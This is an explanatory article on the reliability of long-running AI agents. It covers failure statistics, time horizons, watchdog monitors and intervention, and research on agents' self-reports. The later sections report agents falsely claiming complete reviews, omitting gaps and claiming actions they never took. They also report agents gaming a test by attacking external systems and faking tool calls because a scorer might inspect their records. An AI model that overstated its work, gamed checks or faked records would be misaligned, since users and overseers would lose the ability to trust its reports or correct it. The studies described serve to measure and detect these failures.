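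By the end of the study window, the observer had produced ten silent failures of its own. On the first day its findings were supposed to affect the system's quality scores, the program added them after it had prepared the scoring request, so they had no effect. The reports still labelled them as affecting the scores. People found most of the ten failures by reading the code or questioning the observer's reports.

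Later reviews of the code found more checks that reported success when they themselves had failed. One check, meant to verify the hash chain of an audit log, returned "ok" when the whole log was missing. A scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" both when it found none and when it could not run. A weekly health report had been green for three months while testing the last backup model instead of the main one. The reviewers found these by asking, for each check, what it would output if the thing it checked had already failed.

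The opposite error appeared in September. The assistant sent its messages through two channels, and the delivery program reported total failure if either was down. When one channel failed for eight hours, the other delivered everything, but the jobs recorded their deliveries as failed, and the user received false critical alerts and duplicate messages.

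## Measuring reliability over long runs and deciding when to step in

The mail assistant runs 48 cycles a day, so even if it gets 99% of its cycles right, it is very likely to fail at least once a week. If each cycle succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n cycles in a row all succeed with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.99^48, or about 62%, and the chance of a week (336 cycles) without one is about 3%.

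Catching failures greatly improves these odds. If software detects and repairs nine in ten failures before they do harm, only one cycle in 1,000 ends in a lasting failure, and the chance of a clean week rises to 0.999^336, or about 71%. A 90% chance of a clean week requires no more than one lasting failure in about 3,200 cycles. An owner can't confirm such a rate quickly, because a week without any failure is only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.9%.

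### Why real errors don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they rarely are. The assistant's 03:00 and 03:30 cycles both stopped because of the same rate limit. If 1% of cycles failed independently, two consecutive cycles would both fail about once every seven months. A rate limit makes both fail whenever it lasts into the next cycle.

When failures share a cause, the same average failure rate can also mean fewer but longer outages. Suppose 1% of cycles still fail, but only in outages that each last ten cycles. An outage then begins about once in 1,000 cycles, so 71% of weeks have none, but the owner loses five hours of mail in each outage.

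Errors that enter the agent's memory last longer than the cycle that made them, as the note about Rao's unconfirmed meeting did. If one cycle in 1,000 writes a wrong note, and somebody takes a day to correct each one, about 5% of cycles run with a wrong note in memory. A test that starts every cycle with clean memory would miss the effect of these leftover notes.

Agents also correct some errors without help. An agent may open the wrong message, notice, and open the right one, so a count of errors overstates the number of failures. Because some of these effects raise reliability and others lower it, an operator has to measure the running system and can use the formula only as a rough guide.

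### Measures for an operator

The log supplies most of the useful measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | The mail assistant's night |
|---|---|---|
| Completed-cycle rate | Completed cycles divided by scheduled cycles | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Consistency across repeated runs | Agreement between several runs of the same task from the same starting state | Needs a separate test |
| Time to detection | From the start of the failure to an alert that a person can act on | 14 minutes (03:00 to 03:14), if the alarm worked |
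| Time to repair | From that alert to the next completed cycle | 47 minutes (03:14 to 04:01) |
| Human interventions per week | Times a person restarts, corrects or settles something | One outstanding: the uncertain reply |

The completed-cycle rate has to be the number of completed cycles divided by the number scheduled, because dividing by the number started would leave out cycles that never ran. The fruit-fly instrument's 96% of expected pictures is a rate of this kind. The completed-cycle rate doesn't measure quality, since a completed cycle may have sent a client the wrong answer.

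Detection time can matter more than the failure rate. If an agent runs for a week on average before it breaks, and detecting and repairing the failure takes an hour in total, it works 99.4% of the time. If nobody notices the failure for two days, as happened with the daily job that Wu's system never scheduled, that figure falls to 78%.

Fewer interventions are a good sign only if the number of errors found later doesn't rise, because an owner who has stopped reading the briefings also intervenes less.

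Consistency needs a separate test. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues run each task five times, calculate the share p of successful runs, and score the task as (2p − 1)². A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the score measures repeatability, not success. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The mail assistant's owner could apply this by saving twenty old messages and running each one five times through a copy of the assistant that can't send mail.

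This is one of twelve metrics in the paper, which cover four areas:

- Consistency also includes whether the agent takes similar steps each time and how much its costs vary.
- Robustness compares accuracy under injected tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions with ordinary accuracy.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

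One evaluation covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they ran it again. Most handled injected tool faults well, but many gave different results when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

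Recent models stated confidence closer to their actual success rates than earlier models did. On GAIA, though, they were no better than earlier models at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to those they got wrong. The mail assistant's average confidence could be 90% and match its actual success rate, yet still not help the owner decide which replies to check.

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and short, separate tasks, so their results don't describe an agent with months of notes. Their experience with τ-bench also shows why anyone who writes such tests should check them for errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. An agent that confidently solved a task with a wrong key was marked wrong, which made it look overconfident.

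### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success probability against human time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

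METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart. For GPT-5, they were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. For Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, they were at least 16 hours and about 3 hours. When METR added that model to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

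An agent that works unattended needs a success rate well above 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR's logistic curve can give a rough estimate, using the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. GPT-5's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 5.5. The log-odds at 99% are 3.3 times those at 80%, so the 99% horizon would be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 5.5^3.3, or roughly 280, which makes it about half a minute. Nobody has tested the curve that far out, so this is only an illustration, and newer models would do much better.

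The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. Their doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

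*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR revised its tests in November 2026 to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

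Even a time horizon of several weeks would not show that an agent can run for that long. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a month of the mail assistant's work is a task of a few minutes done 1,440 times, well within the horizon of any recent model. The assistant is hard to run because problems such as wrong notes and expired credentials build up between cycles. METR's tasks are separate, so such problems don't carry over from one to the next. METR also often has to restart runs when its testing infrastructure breaks, which is sensible for measuring a model, but an always-on agent has to survive those breakdowns.

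Success rates on real work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which resembles always-on work, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

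In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from company data that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. OpenAI's figures still doubled in seven months, so they are better evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do than that progress has stalled.

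### Long runs, and runs with no task

Simulated businesses come closer to testing continuous operation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents stock a simulated vending machine, set its prices and try to keep it profitable, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Each decision was simple, and the better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. For example, an agent might assume that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, fail to find the goods, and then pursue a wrong explanation.

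The breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them. The models are from early 2025, so their profits and failure rates are outdated. The way the runs declined is still relevant, because the wrong belief about a delivery spread the same way as the assistant's note about Rao. Checking the stock before acting on the delivery date would have stopped it.

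The real deployments of 26 and 115 days described earlier don't settle how often such declines happen now, because each was a single installation.

A long-running agent also has periods without a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents a memory store and a way to message an operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Six models from 2025 each completed three runs of ten cycles. The agents set themselves projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on their own behaviour in four, and wrote philosophy about their own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time, and Grok 4 did something different in each run.

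One agent designed a search algorithm based on ants and then debugged the code without being able to run it. Another wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. The prompt encouraged activity by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design rather than self-awareness. The study is small and the models are old. Still, an agent with nothing to do may spend money, send messages and fill its memory with text that later cycles will read. If the mail assistant has no new mail and no task due, the harness should end the cycle.

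### A watchdog that learns what normal looks like

A *watchdog* is a program that follows an agent's steps as they happen and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A second language model could review every step, but that can cost more than the agent itself. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a cheaper watchdog on 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets. This watchdog takes under a millisecond per step.

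The watchdog uses three signals: the text of each step turned into numbers, the model's uncertainty about the words it generated, and facts about the action, such as which tool it used, how long it took and whether it returned an error. A small network trained only on successful runs predicts the next step's signals. The watchdog converts the prediction error into a surprise score z and adds it up over time:

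S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Subtracting the constant κ from each step's surprise keeps ordinary variation from building up in the running total S, and the alarm goes off when S crosses a threshold. Suppose κ is 0.5, the threshold is 3, and a drifting agent produces a surprise of 0.9 at every step. No single step comes near the threshold, but S grows by 0.4 each time and crosses it at the eighth step. S drops back to zero if behaviour returns to normal for long enough.

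Dubey measured accuracy as the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network averaged 0.802. A simpler baseline, which measures how unusual the change from one step to the next is, averaged 0.807 with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The network's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the baseline's when at least nine steps followed the start of the fault, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. Combining the two methods raised the average to 0.826. For an agent with short cycles, like the mail assistant, the baseline seems sufficient.

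Either version needs calibration on the agent it will monitor. When Dubey calibrated the watchdog on one small model, Qwen 2.5, and used it on another, Llama 3.1, its accuracy dropped to 0.527 and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama runs raised accuracy to 0.885. An owner who changes the assistant's model or tools should therefore expect to collect new healthy runs before trusting the alarm again.

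The watchdog also can't detect a silent abort, in which the agent stops without giving an answer, because no unusual step occurs. Seven of 30 runs without injected faults failed this way. A five-line check for whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool request caught all seven without a false alarm. The mail assistant's completion heartbeat also detects silent aborts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, missed different kinds of failures than the watchdog did. It detected 55% of failures overall, including every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those involving corrupted content. The watchdog detected all of the corrupted-content cases in the same test.

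Most of Dubey's runs used small models on simple research tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about how many runs used real tools, giving the number as 770 in one place and as all of them in another.

### How many alarms would be false

In one of Dubey's tests, the watchdog caught 54% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy ones. Nearly half of the runs had failed, so about three in four alarms were correct.

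The mail assistant fails far less often. With 336 cycles a week and a 1% failure rate, it has about 3.4 failed cycles and 332.6 healthy ones. If the watchdog performed equally well on them, the week would bring:

- correct alarms: 0.54 × 3.4 ≈ 1.8
- false alarms: 0.17 × 332.6 ≈ 57

Only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take up nearly five hours of the owner's week, and the watchdog would still miss almost half of the failures. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the alarms to be correct.

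Exact checks did much better in the same test. Ordinary code recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on the 63 healthy runs. On 120 later runs, it caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on the 64 healthy ones. Such checks work only where code can determine what should have happened. Even with no false alarms in 127 healthy runs, the true rate could still be about 2%, which would mean up to eight false alarms a week for the mail assistant. The owner could let exact checks send alerts immediately and have the watchdog only mark cycles for a daily review.

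### Waiting or interrupting

Even a correct alarm may not need a response, because agents often fix their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated websites and desktop programs. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help.

Recovery was more common in the tests that included desktop programs (54.8%) than in those on websites alone (32.8%). It typically took two steps in the desktop tests and three in the website tests, although the slowest recovery took 78. On the desktop tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type.

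Agents finished 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error. When they recovered from only some errors, they finished 18%, no better than the 21% they finished when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of this difference, but the pattern still suggests that an agent that has recovered from some errors may need help with the rest.

Interrupting at every error would have been unnecessary about half the time. The study doesn't show how much those interruptions would have disrupted the work, because Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any run. They tested whether software could use the five steps up to an error to predict recovery. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their best method identified 64% of the errors that would persist, and 72% of its warnings were correct, so it could help rank alarms but not replace a person's judgement.

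If an interruption reliably fixes the problem, interrupting is worthwhile when (1 − r) × L is greater than C, where r is the chance that the agent recovers alone, L is the loss from waiting if it doesn't, and C is the loss from interrupting. With r at 55% and an interruption that takes five minutes, waiting is better unless a persistent error would waste more than about 11 minutes. If the mail assistant opens the wrong message, the harness can allow it three more steps. If it is about to delete mail or send a client a doubtful reply, L is large and later recovery can't undo the action, so the harness should stop the agent first.

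The content of an intervention also affects whether it works. Dubey restarted 55 failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. A plain retry succeeded in 16% of cases, and naming the failed check in the prompt raised this to 45%. Adding the finding itself, which often included the correct total, gave 36%, so the improvement didn't come from giving the agent the answer.

Going back to the last visible error may not be far enough. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced 78 failed runs on simulated banking tasks to the earliest required action the agent missed or got wrong. That action came before the point of failure in 62 of the runs, and the median distance was four required steps.

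Agents also became less likely to follow advice as a run continued. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a diagnosis at the start of 173 new attempts and recorded when each agent first went against it. After five tool calls 71% were still following the advice, and after 13 fewer than half were. Repeating corrections during the run repaired another 12% of the failed banking tasks, but Zhao and colleagues warn that intervening too often can derail an agent or make it overcorrect, so they limited how often their system could step in. Their system could also use the benchmark to identify failed runs, which the mail assistant cannot do. Because an agent may stop following advice, a lasting rule, such as never answering a particular client, belongs in the harness, which can block the message every time.

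Some problems are visible only across several actions. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused a model built for long tasks and later restored it with monitoring that examined sequences of actions. The mail assistant's harness could do this on a small scale. One routine reply to a client needs no attention, but the harness should pause the assistant if it starts sending the same reply to thirty clients in a single cycle.

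## How accurate agents' reports of their own work are

The mail assistant reported that it had read all 40 messages, but its log shows that it opened 31. Three studies from 2026 measure how often real agents' reports are inaccurate. Each study counts something different, so their results can't be averaged or ranked.

For OverclaimBench, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of files to review, checked the logs to see whether each agent had opened every file, and looked at what agents with unfinished reviews told the user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the log the closing report mentions in real coding sessions, so a report can score poorly without containing anything false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues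 (2026) checked the claims in real reports against the records. Only their study estimates how many ordinary reports contain a false or unsupported claim.

| Study | Material | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 test runs on five review tasks | Unfinished reviews whose reports claim completeness or leave out the gap |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 5,115 real sessions with both a log and a report | Logged actions that no claim in the report refers to |
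| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | Reports with at least one claim that the records contradict or don't support |

The two studies of real sessions use the same public collection, SWE-chat, so they aren't independent samples. The developers whose sessions are in it chose to publish their logs and may not be typical users.

### Unfinished reviews

The five tasks in OverclaimBench resemble ordinary office work. Agents assessed the security of a billing service, reviewed a company's infrastructure settings, decided whether payments software was ready for release, checked 240 mathematical proofs, and turned 519 planning documents into a work plan. The prompt also asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Nothing in the tasks was broken. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model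 attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code.

A file counts as "touched" if a tool result gave the model at least one line that appears in no other file. One such line from a search is enough, but seeing only the filename doesn't count. Lines also count if they were read by a subagent, a second agent that the main one starts to do part of the work.

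| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| It disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs (622, or 55% of all runs), the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the untouched files.

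In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. Other reports were misleading without stating anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported its incomplete work honestly, stating that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 proofs it had not read.

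The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in 65.9% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. In every incomplete run, Opus 5 either admitted the review was incomplete (25 runs) or falsely claimed it was complete (36 runs). A test that counted only explicit false claims would have ranked Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest model.

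The "touched" criterion is lenient. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file covered less than half of the lines. The mail assistant's claim to have read all 40 messages would probably meet it, because the model received the subject lines of the nine messages it never opened. Under a stricter criterion, more reviews would count as incomplete and probably more claims as false.

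An incomplete review can still be a good one. Someone asked to write a one-page security brief might search for risky patterns and skip most of the files. The agent's mistake was claiming to have read those files, or not answering when the user had asked what the review covered.

### What the user misses

To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they had removed it.

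Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. They missed more mainly because they hadn't read the files, not because of the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most (76.8%), partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find, but their users had a warning that something might be missing.

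In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers required agents to split a large review among subagents in half of the runs and prohibited subagents in the other half. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

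Despite the rise, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 when subagents were used, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been different in kind. For example, a subagent may have skipped a few files without the main agent having any sign of it. Delegation was an improvement for users, but they still needed to check reports of complete coverage.

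Ordinary code determined which files an agent had touched. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the report of an incomplete review disclosed the gap. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed the review was complete or merely left out the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The repeated judgments show that the model's verdicts are stable, but not that a person would agree with them.

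The researchers chose large folders and scattered defects because simpler setups didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models. The experiment is strong evidence that current agents overclaim on long, tedious reviews, but its percentages don't apply to short tasks, such as a mail assistant reading two new messages.

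### What a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan, the log and the report by sorting the contents of each into six types of action, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE (running a command). Suppose the mail assistant plans to open a client's message, save the attachment and run a virus scan. It then makes five tool calls and reports, "I saved the attachment and scanned it for viruses."

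- Plan P: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE
- Log L: READ (list the mail), READ (open the message), WRITE (save the attachment), READ (open the attachment), WRITE (save a note)
- Report R: WRITE, EXECUTE

*Divergence* is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. |P| is the number of planned steps. Here the longest shared sequence is READ, WRITE, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

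*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Om = 1 − (actions the report refers to) / |L|

The report mentions one of the five logged actions, saving the attachment, so omission is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The claim about the virus scan matches nothing in the log and is false. Omission doesn't measure false claims, so a report without any could score just as badly.

In the real sessions, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of actions. A language model given only the report and asked to list the types of action in the log identified about a fifth of them.

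Most of this omission occurs because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so even a fully accurate report of that length could cover at most 4 of the 59 actions, or 7%. A summary that listed all 59 would be too long to be useful. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but that difference is too small to help identify bad sessions.

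Leaving something out of a report is therefore a fault only if the missing information would have changed what the reader did next, or if the reader had asked for it. The mail assistant's owner needs to know that two cycles stopped early and that one reply may not have gone out, but doesn't need a list of the 31 messages the assistant opened. By the same test, the agents in the module-shadowing study should have mentioned that untrusted code had run. Counting omissions gives an unreported search the same weight as an unreported security problem.

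### Reports that follow the plan

The virus-scan report matches the assistant's plan better than it matches the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with a third score:

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Both items in the report appear in the plan in the right order, but only one appears in the log, so the score is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and a negative score means the opposite.

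Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports weren't generally skewed toward the plan. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan. The correlation between divergence and the score was 0.55, and it hardly weakened when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

Part of that correlation comes from the formulas. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be positive. In general, the score can't exceed Div × |P| / |R|, which rises with divergence. In the virus-scan example, this limit is 1/3 × 3/2 = 0.5, equal to the score. High divergence allows high scores but doesn't guarantee them, and scores did tend to be higher in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan. The drift is therefore probably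 real, but weaker than the correlation suggests.

Agents might misreport their work by claiming to have done what would normally come next. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log ended with commands that only displayed the changes' status. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) after eleven commands that only inspected an automated test run.

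### Wrong claims in ordinary reports

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports they sampled, or 37.24%. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained more than one. A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test didn't by itself make a claim unfaithful. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Claims that couldn't be settled from the surviving records didn't count against a report, so the true share may be higher.

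To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers used a different sample of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
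| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They don't describe the 435 sampled reports. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenges, because users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong count.

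The 235 overstated successes usually involved real work. In 110 of them, part of the job was missing. In 71, the result failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One of those agents tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

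Correcting a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. A few much longer cases raised these averages above the medians, which were three messages and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. A language model assigned the dissatisfaction labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

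The false report caused only part of this effort, because the figures include the time the agent spent finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary even after an honest report. In the case of the wrong repository, the agent had to find the right one, push the changes there and check that they had arrived. But the figures leave out the time users spent reading and testing before they noticed the problem, and any harm from errors they never noticed.

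### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. The researchers compared 61 of the builder agents' final reports with those agents' own records. A report counted as unsupported only if the records contradicted it, not merely because the finished agent later failed on new cases. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

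Nine of the 61 reports failed this check, and all nine claimed completion. The records therefore contradicted almost a quarter of the 40 reports that claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine contradictions had been spread at random over all the reports, they would all have fallen on completion claims only about 2% of the time. Admissions of failure also contain fewer claims that a record could contradict, which may explain part of the difference. It still makes sense for an owner with little time to check reports of completion first.

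In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program produced the required reports on both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. Qwen3.6 said a web-research agent was complete and every citation was in order. One round earlier, a judge had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

The agents that these builders produced or modified also made false claims. Wang and colleagues checked 33 modified agents on new cases, and 13 made at least one claim about their work that contradicted the logs or the state of the system. One agent reported applying a change exactly once, but the record showed it had never applied the change locally.

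Developers also discuss such claims in system cards, which describe their tests of a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The website All Things How reports that Anthropic had already found that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally reported partly finished tasks as complete. Companies have little reason to invent such faults, so the cards are good evidence that the problem exists in commercial models. They are less useful for comparing companies, because each chooses its own tests and categories.

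### Overclaiming, hallucination and deception

A hallucination is a false statement about the world or a source text, such as an invented phone number for a client. An overclaim is a false statement an agent makes about its own work, such as saying it read a message it never opened. The log records what the agent did, so it can show that the message was never opened, but it usually can't show whether the phone number is right.

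Deception also requires an intent to mislead, which a log doesn't record. In OverclaimBench, the model's input included the results of the tool calls, so it had the information it needed for an accurate report. It could therefore have avoided the false claims, but that doesn't show it was trying to mislead anyone. The prompts gave it nothing to hide, whereas experiments on deliberate deception typically give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal.

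Other evidence bears more directly on whether agents intend to deceive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation attacked Hugging Face's systems while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation, which found that agents expected the test's scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faking a record because an inspector may read it is much closer to deception than overstating the number of files read.

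A model can also do well on one kind of honesty and badly on another. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. Neither result shows how often the model will overstate its own work.

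### Why agents overclaim

The best-supported explanation for false reports is that training rewards the appearance of success. A grader that reads only the final report may score a confident claim of completion higher than an admission that the work is incomplete. OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

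The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and in OverclaimBench they still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so this result doesn't prove that the training failed. The training may have taught them to report that a task is impossible, but not to report that they stopped early on a possible one.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce overclaims. The grader may be unable to tell finished work from a claim that it is finished, in which case it should also check the log. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so they never learned what to report when they hadn't. In that case, adding long, tedious tasks would help more than checking the log. The researchers didn't test either explanation, which would take an experiment that changed only the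 reward and then measured the reports.

Lost context can't explain most of the overclaims in OverclaimBench. The files for every task fit in the context window of every commercial model, and those for the billing-service task took up 3.5% of the smallest window. On that task, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files but reported that it had read the full source. Context limits may have affected the open-weight models. They matter more for an agent that runs for weeks, because a summary of its earlier work can omit that a task is unfinished. None of these studies measured how many false reports arise that way.

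A model might also write its report from what it planned or expected to happen. The drift that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found fits this explanation, but they acknowledge that it could also come from training that favours coherent stories. Researchers could test the first explanation by removing the plan from the model's input before it writes the report.

A small observation from OverclaimBench supports the same conclusion. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with one faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. When it did, its report described the correct version of that step from the standard argument. The report also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model had received the whole file, so unread material doesn't explain these errors. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar proof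 and described that one instead.

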